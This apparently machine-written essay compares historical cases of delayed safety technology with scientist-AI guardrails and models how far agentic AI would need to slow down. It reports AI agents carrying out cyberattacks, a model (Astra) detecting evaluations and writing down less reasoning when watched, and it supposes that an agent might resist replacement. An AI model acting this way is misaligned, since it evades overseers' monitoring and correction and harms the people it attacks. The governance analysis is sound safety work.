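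General Electric and Westinghouse then sold plants at a loss to get ahead. In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed price of about US$66 million. The two companies sold about a dozen plants at fixed prices, and later estimates put their combined losses at up to US$1 billion. In 1966 and 1967 American utilities ordered about 50 more reactors, before Oyster Creek had produced any power. Liebowitz and Margolis expect the owner of a better technology to break lock-in by selling below cost, but here the companies that already had the lead did so.

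Other countries followed. The United States offered Europe enriched uranium and loans for American reactors, and France gave up its own gas-cooled design in 1969. Britain, which had opened a gas-cooled power station in 1956, kept building gas-cooled reactors for longer, but one station with an improved design, Dungeness B, took 18 years to build. Britain's next design was a light-water reactor, which opened in 1995. Canada kept its heavy-water design, which runs on unenriched uranium, and exported it to several countries. So lock-in was incomplete where a government was willing to pay for an alternative.

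Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran a small molten-salt reactor, an alternative to the light-water design, from 1965 to 1969. The US government ended the programme in the 1970s, mainly because it preferred another alternative, sodium-cooled reactors that would produce more fuel than they used. Those reactors never became commercial in the United States either.

### Whether the rivals were safer

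*Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) claims that light-water reactors blocked designs that were both safer and more economical. The best argument that light-water reactors are less safe concerns leftover heat. Just after shutdown, a reactor's fuel still produces about 6% of its full power, so a plant that generates 3,000 MW of heat must get rid of about 180 MW. If the cooling stops, the fuel can melt within hours. This happened at Three Mile Island in 1979 and in three reactors at Fukushima in 2011, all light-water reactors.

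The other designs had advantages here, but they also had faults of their own:

| Design | Safety advantage | Known trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Gas-cooled with graphite | The core heats up slowly if cooling fails | A British military reactor cooled by air caught fire in 1957 |
| Heavy water | A large tank of cool water surrounds the fuel channels | The reaction speeds up if the coolant boils away |
| Sodium-cooled | The coolant does not need high pressure | A sodium leak and fire in 1995 closed Japan's Monju reactor for more than 14 years |
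| Molten salt | Operators can drain the liquid fuel into cooled tanks | In 1994 engineers found that radioactive gas had escaped from Oak Ridge's stored fuel into nearby pipes |

The worst reactor accident, at Chernobyl in 1986, involved a Soviet design that combined graphite with water cooling. Some rival designs were also unreliable. Fort St. Vrain, a gas-cooled plant in Colorado, had repeated water leaks and produced only about 15% of its possible output before it closed in 1989.

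Operating records could not have shown whether another reactor design was safer. Commercial light-water reactors have had four meltdowns in very roughly 15,000 reactor-years, or about one per 4,000. To show with 95% confidence that another design does better, engineers would need about 12,000 reactor-years without a meltdown, and the Oak Ridge reactor ran for about four years. The case for a new reactor therefore has to rest on physics and deliberate tests of particular failures, much as the case for scientist AI rests on a theoretical argument and tests of small models.

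### The pebble-bed reactor's long wait

The pebble-bed reactor, a type of gas-cooled reactor, has made the most progress towards such proof. Its uranium sits inside thousands of graphite balls, and helium carries the heat away. Germany ran a small one, the AVR, for 21 years. Krüger, Bergerfurth and colleagues (1991) described tests there that simulated a loss of coolant, and noted that no one had deliberately put any other nuclear power plant through such conditions without emergency cooling.

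Germany did not build on this success. A larger pebble-bed plant released radioactive dust in 1986, after a ball jammed in a pipe, and closed permanently three years later. Although the physical principle worked, measurements at the AVR showed that parts of its core had run more than 200°C hotter than its operators had calculated.

China took up the design. Its HTR-PM, a two-reactor plant in Shandong province, entered commercial operation in December 2023, according to Nuclear News' *Chinese pebble-bed reactor passes “meltdown” test* (2024). Engineers had tested one reactor on 13 August that year and the other on 1 September (IFLScience, *China Has Created The First Ever Meltdown-Proof Nuclear Reactor*). In the first test, they switched off the pumps that move the helium and supply water while the reactor was producing 200 MW of heat, four-fifths of its design power. The control rods dropped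 in and stopped the reaction, and the leftover heat escaped without active cooling. New Atlas reports that temperatures stabilised in about 35 hours.

Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone* reports that the researchers called this the first such demonstration at commercial scale. GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation, accepts the result but cautions that HTR-PM has inherently safe characteristics without being an inherently safe reactor. For example, the tests did not cover a steam leak into the hot graphite.

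This kind of safety requires a much larger core for the same power. *China Built a Nuclear Power Plant That Technically Can't Melt Down* quotes the researchers as putting the core's power density at about 1/30 of that of a common light-water reactor. The two reactors together supply about 200 MW of electricity, so it would take ten of them to match one large light-water reactor of 1,000 MW. Meanwhile, light-water reactors have improved. Westinghouse's AP1000, which first ran in China in 2018, can cool itself for 72 hours without operators or outside power, so a buyer can now get part of the new design's advantage without changing technology.

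Other advanced reactors are still at an early stage. China approved a larger pebble-bed plant in 2024, in a project that also includes two light-water reactors. In the United States, TerraPower broke ground on a sodium-cooled plant in Wyoming in June 2024, Kairos Power is building a small salt-cooled demonstration reactor in Tennessee, and X-energy plans a pebble-bed plant in Texas. TerraPower had already announced a delay of at least two years because Russia was the only commercial supplier of the fuel it needed. None of the three American projects was selling electricity in 2026.

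The tests in Shandong came more than 30 years after the 1991 paper on the AVR. Few customers wanted to pay for a first large plant when they could buy a familiar one, and this caused more of the delay than physics did. Scientist AI could also struggle to find buyers after a successful small demonstration.

### Memory-safe programming languages

A program in C or C++, languages from the 1970s and 1980s, can accidentally read or write outside the memory that belongs to its data, and attackers exploit such errors to take over machines. Rust, whose first stable version came out in 2015, prevents most of these errors by checking the program before it runs. Java had offered similar protection since 1995, but it gives programmers less control over the machine, so it could not replace C++ in the lowest layers of an operating system.

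The best figures come from Google's Android. Memory errors had been the largest source of its security flaws since the first release, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Memory safety*. Their share of those flaws fell from 76% to 24% over six years, and their number fell from 223 in 2019 to under 50 in 2024 (The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%*). Vander Stoep (2025) reported in *Rust in Android* that the share had dropped below 20% for the first time.

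Google managed this without rewriting most of its old code. Programs in Rust and C++ can call each other, so its programmers could write new parts in Rust and leave the rest alone. The old parts become safer as people find and fix their flaws. If an old program has 1,000 flaws and programmers remove half of the remaining ones every two years, 125 are left after six years, provided that nobody adds more.

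Vander Stoep, who works on Android at Google, estimates that Rust has reduced the density of memory flaws more than a thousandfold. Google had found one potential memory flaw in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 in the older C and C++ code. An estimate based on one flaw is imprecise, but even the top of the 95% confidence interval is only 1.1 per million lines, about 900 times lower than in the older code. A bigger problem with the comparison is that attackers and testers have had much longer to find flaws in the older code.

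Rust also saved Google work. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and Google undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. By 2025, its Android programmers were adding slightly more net lines of Rust than of C++. American security agencies have urged companies to adopt memory-safe languages, but no law required Google to do so. If Bengio is right that scientist AI will be more capable as well as safer, AI companies would have a similar self-interested reason to switch.

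### Substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, began as a safer design. Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, and leaks sometimes killed people in their homes. In 1928, chemists at General Motors found that CFCs could do the same job without the risk of fire or poisoning. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light.

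The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but refrigeration changed little. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its research on substitutes around 1980 because they would cost more and nobody had to buy them. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which at first required members to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

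HFC-134a, the main substitute for CFCs in cars and household refrigerators, was not yet in commercial production. The treaty gave chemical companies a guaranteed market, and they began selling HFC-134a around 1990. Manufacturers had to change lubricants and seals but could keep much the same refrigerator design, and owners could keep their old refrigerators until they wore out. Governments then tightened the treaty to end CFC production in rich countries by 1996 and in developing countries by 2010, with a few exceptions. World CFC production fell from about a million tonnes a year in the late 1980s to almost nothing.

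The treaty also restricted trade with countries that refused to join, and a fund helped poorer members pay for the change. But emissions of one banned CFC rose for several years after 2012, largely because of illegal production in eastern China, and fell again after scientists exposed it. Over a century, a tonne of the substitute, HFC-134a, warms the climate more than 1,000 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide, so governments agreed in 2016 to phase down such gases as well.

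The refrigeration industry switched away from CFCs at least a decade after the first warning, but the switch still prevented most of the harm because ozone loss builds up slowly. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040. A late scientist AI could do as much good only if the danger from agents also grew slowly and stayed reversible.

### Air brakes and automatic couplers

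On American freight trains in the 1880s, brakemen climbed along the tops of moving cars to turn hand brakes, and stepped between cars to join them with a metal link and pin. Safer equipment already existed. George Westinghouse patented his first air brake in 1869 (Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads*), and Eli Janney patented a self-locking coupler in 1873 (Trains' *Railcar couplers*).

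Railways soon fitted automatic couplers and air brakes to passenger trains. One line adopted Janney's coupler after a test in 1874 and refitted 152 passenger cars within four years, but left its 5,000 freight cars unchanged, according to Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World*. *Air Brakes for Freight Trains* (Usselman, 1984) cites federal counts showing that about 92% of American passenger cars had automatic air brakes in 1889, compared with fewer than 8% of freight cars.

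Freight cars were harder to change because railways constantly exchanged them. Around 1890, many large companies had between 17% and 45% of their cars on other companies' lines at any time, according to ASME, an American engineering society. If a railway bought new couplers, many of them would end up on other lines, alongside old equipment. Usselman finds that most companies equipped their freight trains only after the industry had learned to coordinate technical changes. Western railways under common ownership could act together more easily, and by 1891 the Northern Pacific had air brakes on 75–80% of its freight cars, according to notes hosted by Stanford University.

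The air brake also wasn't ready for long freight trains when it was patented. The front cars braked well before the rear ones, which then ran into them violently. Westinghouse solved this with a faster valve in 1887, after trials on a railway in Iowa. The safer brake was therefore available for freight about six years before Congress acted, rather than 24. The industry's standard coupler shape, which let different makers' couplers work together (Webb, in *The Economics Of Railroad Construction*), also dates from the late 1880s.

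Compensation for injured workers gave the companies little financial reason to hurry. Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* reports that around 1900 only about half of fatal work accidents led to any compensation, and that payments averaged half a year's pay. But the new equipment also made railways more productive, and companies began installing it after 1888. The first federal accident statistics, published in 1889–1890, then strengthened the campaign for a law.

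The U.S. Safety Appliance Act of 1893 required automatic couplers and enough power brakes on interstate trains from January 1898, with a US$100 penalty for each violation. It also made it harder for companies to argue in court that injured workers had accepted the risk. Under another provision, a railway that had fitted enough brakes could refuse cars without them. The old equipment had been useful because every railway accepted it, but now each railway that changed gave its neighbours a reason to change too.

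Regulators extended the deadline for automatic couplers to August 1900, according to McDonald (1993), in *The Federal Railroad Safety Program*. In 1898 and 1899, 362 trainmen died and 10,345 were injured while coupling or uncoupling cars. At the rates of 1901, after the deadline had passed, about 90 fewer would have died and 6,400 fewer would have been injured. By 1910, 99.3% of equipment had automatic couplers, up from less than 8% in 1889.

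According to McDonald's figures, coupling killed 1.7 of every 1,000 trainmen in 1893 and 0.7 in 1908, and the injury rate fell from 49 to 11. The law cannot account for all of this decline, because deaths dropped from 310 to 181 in the first year, long before any deadline, as an economic depression set in.

### What let latecomers win

| | Rivals to light water | Memory-safe languages | CFC substitutes | Brakes and couplers |
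|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maturity when the choice came | Mostly experimental | Ready for new code by about 2020 | Main substitute still in development | Ready for freight by about 1887 |
| Switching cost | Very high, with new plants and fuel supplies | Low for new code, high for old | Moderate | Moderate per car, but for a million cars |
| Compatibility | Same electricity grid, different fuel and parts | High | Fairly high in new machines | Low until most railways changed |
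| Visible accidents | Rare but famous | Frequent cyberattacks | The ozone hole | Thousands of injuries a year |
| Legal compulsion | None | None | International treaty | Federal law |
| Result | Still rare in 2026 | A growing share of new code | Almost complete replacement | Almost complete replacement |

Accidents alone did little to spread safer designs. After Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, many countries ordered fewer reactors overall, which left an even smaller market for safer designs. Thousands of railway workers were injured each year for decades before Congress acted. The discovery of the ozone hole led to faster action because governments were already negotiating and chemical companies knew roughly what could replace CFCs.

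Rust did not need to be mandated because it works alongside existing code. On the railways, legal requirements brought in safer equipment even though it worked poorly with the equipment already in use. Alternative reactors were neither compatible with existing systems nor required by law, and American regulators wrote many of their safety rules with light-water reactors in mind. Maturity mattered less than it seems, since the Montreal Protocol was agreed before the main substitute for the chemicals it restricted was on sale. But DuPont and its competitors already knew how to make similar chemicals, whereas nobody has yet trained a scientist AI to the full design.

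These four cases cannot show how often safer designs succeed. They are well known partly because their outcomes were dramatic, and a different selection might suggest different conditions for success. In two of the four, people disagreed about which design was safer or later found that the new one caused a different harm.

The comparison with AI is weakest on speed and control. Unlike the link-and-pin coupler, which did not improve while Congress debated, AI agents improve within months, and a sufficiently capable one might try to stop people from replacing it. The railways took seven years to comply with the coupler law, and rich countries took about nine to stop producing CFCs after signing the treaty. If a safe agent built from scientist AI first worked between 2030 and 2035, as estimated, it would come into general use between 2037 and 2044 after a similar delay.

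A guardrail has better precedents, because companies could add it to the agents they already run, as Google added Rust to Android. Google took about five years to cut Android's memory flaws by more than three-quarters. At that pace, a guardrail that first worked at the end of 2027 would not be in general use until the end of 2032. AI companies could move much faster, since they run many of their agents on their own servers and would not have to refit a million scattered freight cars. They could not add a guardrail to open-weight models already on other people's computers.

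## How much agentic AI would have to slow down

Plans that rely on scientist AI work only if it matures before agents become dangerous. If AI companies automate their own research by the end of 2027, agents would have to improve at about a third of the expected pace for a guardrail to be in use in time, and at about an eighth of the expected pace for a safe agent. If the danger is six years away, only the safe agent would require a slowdown. The pauses that companies tried in 2026 were far shorter than the 2027 forecast would require.

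### The required pace

Let G be the number of years until agents reach a dangerous capability at the expected pace, M the years until the needed stage of scientist AI works, and A the adoption lag. If agents improve at a fraction r of the expected pace, the danger arrives after G / r years. Scientist AI comes first if M + A is no more than that, so

r ≤ G / (M + A)

Suppose agentic AI would become dangerous in two years at its expected pace, while scientist AI needs four years to develop and one more to be adopted. For scientist AI to be in use in time, agents can improve at no more than 2 / 5, or 40%, of the expected pace. The slowdown may also hold back scientist AI. If its developers work at 80% of their usual pace, four years of development become five, and the limit falls to 2 / 6, or 33%.

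The inputs in the table are illustrative. The fast forecast comes from Lifland and colleagues, who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The table uses the end of that year, so G is 1. The slow forecast is the Metaculus date for the first general AI system, October 2032, so G is about 6. M is the middle of the range estimated earlier for each stage, and A is a guess.

| Use | M | A | Highest pace, fast forecast | Same, with scientist AI at 80% of its pace | Highest pace, slow forecast |
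|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail adapted from an existing model | 2 years | 1 year | 33% | 29% | No slowdown needed |
| Predictor at frontier scale | 4 years | 1 year | 20% | 17% | No slowdown needed |
| Safe agent | 6 years | 2 years | 13% | 11% | 75% |

The result depends most on when agentic systems become dangerous. Under the fast forecast, the limit for the frontier-scale predictor is 33% if M is two years and 14% if M is six, the two ends of M's estimated range. Lengthening the adoption lag from six months to two years lowers the limit only from 22% to 17%. But if the danger is six years away instead of one, no slowdown is needed, though the one-year and six-year forecasts concern different milestones.

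The extra time needed is M + A − G. Under the fast forecast, that is two years for the guardrail, four for the predictor and seven for the safe agent.

### Dangers that have already arrived

Agents have already carried out serious cyberattacks, so for that danger G is zero and no slowdown can help scientist AI arrive first. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that people could go on using current models if companies stopped building better ones. That is good for customers, but a halt would therefore leave the dangerous models in place. They would still have to be contained, which includes restricting who can use their most dangerous abilities, protecting the models from theft and monitoring what they do.

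Worse cyberattacks may still be preventable. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. As of December, that leaves three to nine months. A guardrail that takes three years to build and adopt would be ready before such a swarm only if agent development slowed to between 8% and 25% of the expected pace.

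### How long companies paused

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused training on GPT-6 Astra for a little more than two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI also paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests. About half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. OpenAI released Astra even though the testers had said they could not tell whether it was safe.

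In late September the Associated Press reported a second pause, in which OpenAI stopped training its latest models until it was confident it had better safeguards. New releases continued, and by early December the newest frontier model was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to thezvi's *AI #197*.

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay. Dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were due to follow. But the company continued other research and released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to *Страх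 от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news report.

### What the proposals would achieve

More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in the summer of 2026. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They did not propose a particular pace, so the letter is not directly comparable with the limits in the table.

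Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies used that time to improve alignment. Under the fast forecast, two extra years would be just enough for a guardrail, but one would be too few. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legislation instead. One of the proposed rules would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic will try a 14-day version.

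*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses a forecasting model from Lifland's group to estimate how much time such measures would gain. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) makes a similar estimate for a stricter proposal. Under this proposal, from January 2027, companies would use no more than 15% of their computing power to make AI more capable, and auditors would check how they used the rest.

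| Measure | Estimated delay | Equivalent pace if the danger is a year away |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days | 99% |
| 14-day wait for new models | 2 weeks | 96% |
| 60–90-day wait for new models | 2 months | 86% |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | 1 year | 50% |
| Needed for a guardrail, fast forecast | 2 years | 33% |

Delaying one training run gains so little because research continues in the meantime. The estimates for the waiting periods assume that the rules apply from January 2027, or throughout the period of fastest progress. They measure the delay to a superhuman AI researcher; the delay to AI that can do nearly all office work would be roughly twice as long. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once AI starts improving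 itself. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks, and he considers Anthropic's offer hopelessly inadequate.

All the modelled delays come from one group, which wants a much longer slowdown. But the 14-day wait would give a guardrail enough time only if it delayed agentic AI by about 50 times as long as the group estimates.

Bengio asked for more than any of these measures. He told CBS News in November that the advance towards ever more capable systems has to stop, especially the use of computing power to train the next generation of models. He said that most computing power now goes into training future machines, when people could be using it to benefit from the ones they have. He did not name a limit or a duration, or say how best to slow down. If everyone stopped training more capable agents until scientist AI was ready, all its stages would have enough time.

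### Limits that depend on safety

Another approach is to hold back agents until safety research reaches a milestone. Amodei wants the government to be able to block the training or use of models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed something similar on 22 November, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Companies would agree not to cross common limits until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete goal. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea, but Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

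This approach would suit scientist AI well, because nobody would have to know G or M in advance. If the milestone were a guardrail that catches a third of the harmful actions existing monitors miss, agents would stay below the limit until one existed, whether that took two years or six.

Companies might still find ways around the perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinitely bad perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. They also think further training may be enough to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, in which case the limit would come too late. They still support the proposal because companies could start with a flawed standard and improve it.

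### Political and legal obstacles

President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's November proposals were also poorly received outside Anthropic.

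Congress may be more willing to act from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses, though Stanton (2026) thinks the White House could resist (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026). In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks governments will soon try to control the pace of AI development, and worries that they will choose a flawed method because nobody has prepared a better one.

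Companies can't easily arrange a slowdown themselves. A company that holds back gives its rivals time to win customers, investors and researchers, so none wants to go first. Agreeing to slow down together could break American competition law, because a court might treat the agreement as a plan to restrict output or innovation. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, finds that existing exemptions offer only partial protection, so companies would need the government's involvement and perhaps a new law.

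Each company would also need proof that the others were complying. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every kind of slowdown requires audited reports of how companies use their computing power, because a company could otherwise do banned research on unmonitored chips. Evaluators inside the companies could help check compliance, but *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) says that companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

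### Whether limits would also slow scientist AI

Larsen and Dean's cap would cover any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. They list generating or filtering data and training more capable models as central examples. If an AI company contextualized its training data and built a frontier-scale predictor, much of that work would probably fall under the cap. Bengio believes scientist AI will be more capable than ordinary models, which would make an exemption harder to defend.

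A limit that slowed both sides equally would be useless to a project that was already behind. If agents and scientist AI both work at a fraction r of their usual pace, scientist AI arrives first only if

M / r + A ≤ G / r, or r ≤ (G − M) / A

When M is larger than G, the right-hand side is negative, so no pace is slow enough. Under the fast forecast, this is true of all three uses in the table. A slowdown therefore has to target agents, or at least slow them much more than it slows scientist AI.

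That should be possible at first, because LawZero's small models need so little computing power that a cap on the leading companies would hardly affect them. In Larsen and Dean's example of a company before and after their proposal, the share of computing power used for research that does not make AI more capable rises from 4% to 11%. A company could use some of the increase to develop guardrails. An exemption for the frontier-scale predictor would need strict auditing, because companies could relabel ordinary research as scientist AI. In the longer version of the proposal, also called *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that companies describe about 30 randomly chosen projects in each report. They estimate that further checks could keep errors to about 6%.

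A slowdown would also make scientist AI's task easier. The earlier estimate was that the length of tasks agents can complete would grow 23-fold over the 18 months of building and using a guardrail. At a third of the pace, it would grow less than threefold in that time, so each guardrail would stay useful for much longer.

A slowdown would help the frontier-scale predictor even more. If leading companies multiply their training compute by five each year, a predictor finished in four years would have to match models trained with 625 times today's compute. If they took five years to multiply it by five, the figure would be 3.6 times. The slowdown might leave LawZero without better AI tools for its research, but the estimates of M already assume that its tools won't improve.

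### Unused compute and ideas

Companies may continue to buy chips and discover better training methods while a limit stops them from using either, so they could catch up quickly if the limit ends. Suppose agents improve at a third of the expected pace for three years, while companies make all the usual discoveries without applying them. The agents would have gained one year's worth of expected progress, but the companies would know how to give them about three years' worth. A guardrail that could handle the existing agents might be useless against the ones companies could build once the limit ended.

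Leicht's related objection to a full pause is that a country might have to resume development later in a worse position. Larsen, Lifland and Westover accept that almost every method of slowing AI leaves something unused that could speed up progress later. They reply that the delay is harmful overall only if this faster progress does more damage than the extra time prevents, and that governments could also lift the limits gradually or keep them permanently. They would prefer to restrict research on better training methods too, so that fewer unused ideas build up and fewer can be stolen.

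The safest plan would be to lift a limit on agentic AI only after a scientist AI guardrail had worked in tests against more capable agents. This is another reason to tie limits to a milestone rather than a fixed end date. Even then, companies would have to release the advances they had held back in small steps, with time to update the guardrail after each one.

### Developers who do not slow down

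G depends on whichever developer reaches dangerous capability first. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, the Chinese companies may get there first. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. Much of what they learn comes from distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers.

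Under the fast forecast, American companies reach dangerous capability in one year. Chinese companies reach it in about 1.6 years if they continue at the same speed, seven months behind. If an American slowdown immediately cut off everything they learn from American models, they might take about 2.1 years. An American slowdown could gain valuable time, but under these assumptions it would not be enough on its own even for the earliest stage, the guardrail, which would take three years.

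ChinaTalk is more optimistic, but about whether the United States would keep its lead if it slowed down. American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, and slower American progress would give Chinese companies less to copy. Amodei wants to preserve that lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But scientist AI needs every developer of dangerous agents to take longer, and an American lead alone doesn't ensure that.

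Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate that agreement. If the negotiations failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without letting China win.

Alongside his research, Bengio calls for international agreements. In his April interview with Wiblin, he described a simple treaty that a group of democratic countries could start. Members would develop advanced AI only by safe methods, perhaps including scientist AI. They would also promise not to use advanced AI to dominate other countries, and would share its benefits. Such a treaty would give scientist AI a role even before it was ready, because members would need an approved way to build advanced systems. But so far, the United States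 and China have agreed only on smaller steps, such as a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

### Working on scientist AI without a slowdown

Bengio would continue his research even if no government or company slowed down, and the table gives some support for doing so. Under the slow forecast, both the guardrail and the frontier-scale predictor arrive in time at the present pace. Someone who gives the slow forecast a 30% chance and the fast one 70% should therefore give them a 30% chance of arriving in time, provided the method works and the estimates of M are right. Even a late guardrail could prevent some of the accidents after the first.

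Research now would also make a later slowdown more useful. Each year LawZero cuts from M reduces the extra time it needs by a year. If the frontier-scale predictor took three years instead of four, agents could improve at 25% of the expected pace instead of 20%. Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. If LawZero had a trained model and published tests, governments would have a clearer idea of what a slowdown was for.

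The case is weaker for someone who is confident in the fast forecast and expects no slowdown. In that scenario, the frontier-scale predictor would arrive four years too late and an adapted guardrail two years too late. Someone with this view should want LawZero to put most of its effort into getting a guardrail working sooner, even a rough one, and should consider campaigning for limits on agents at least as urgent as the research.
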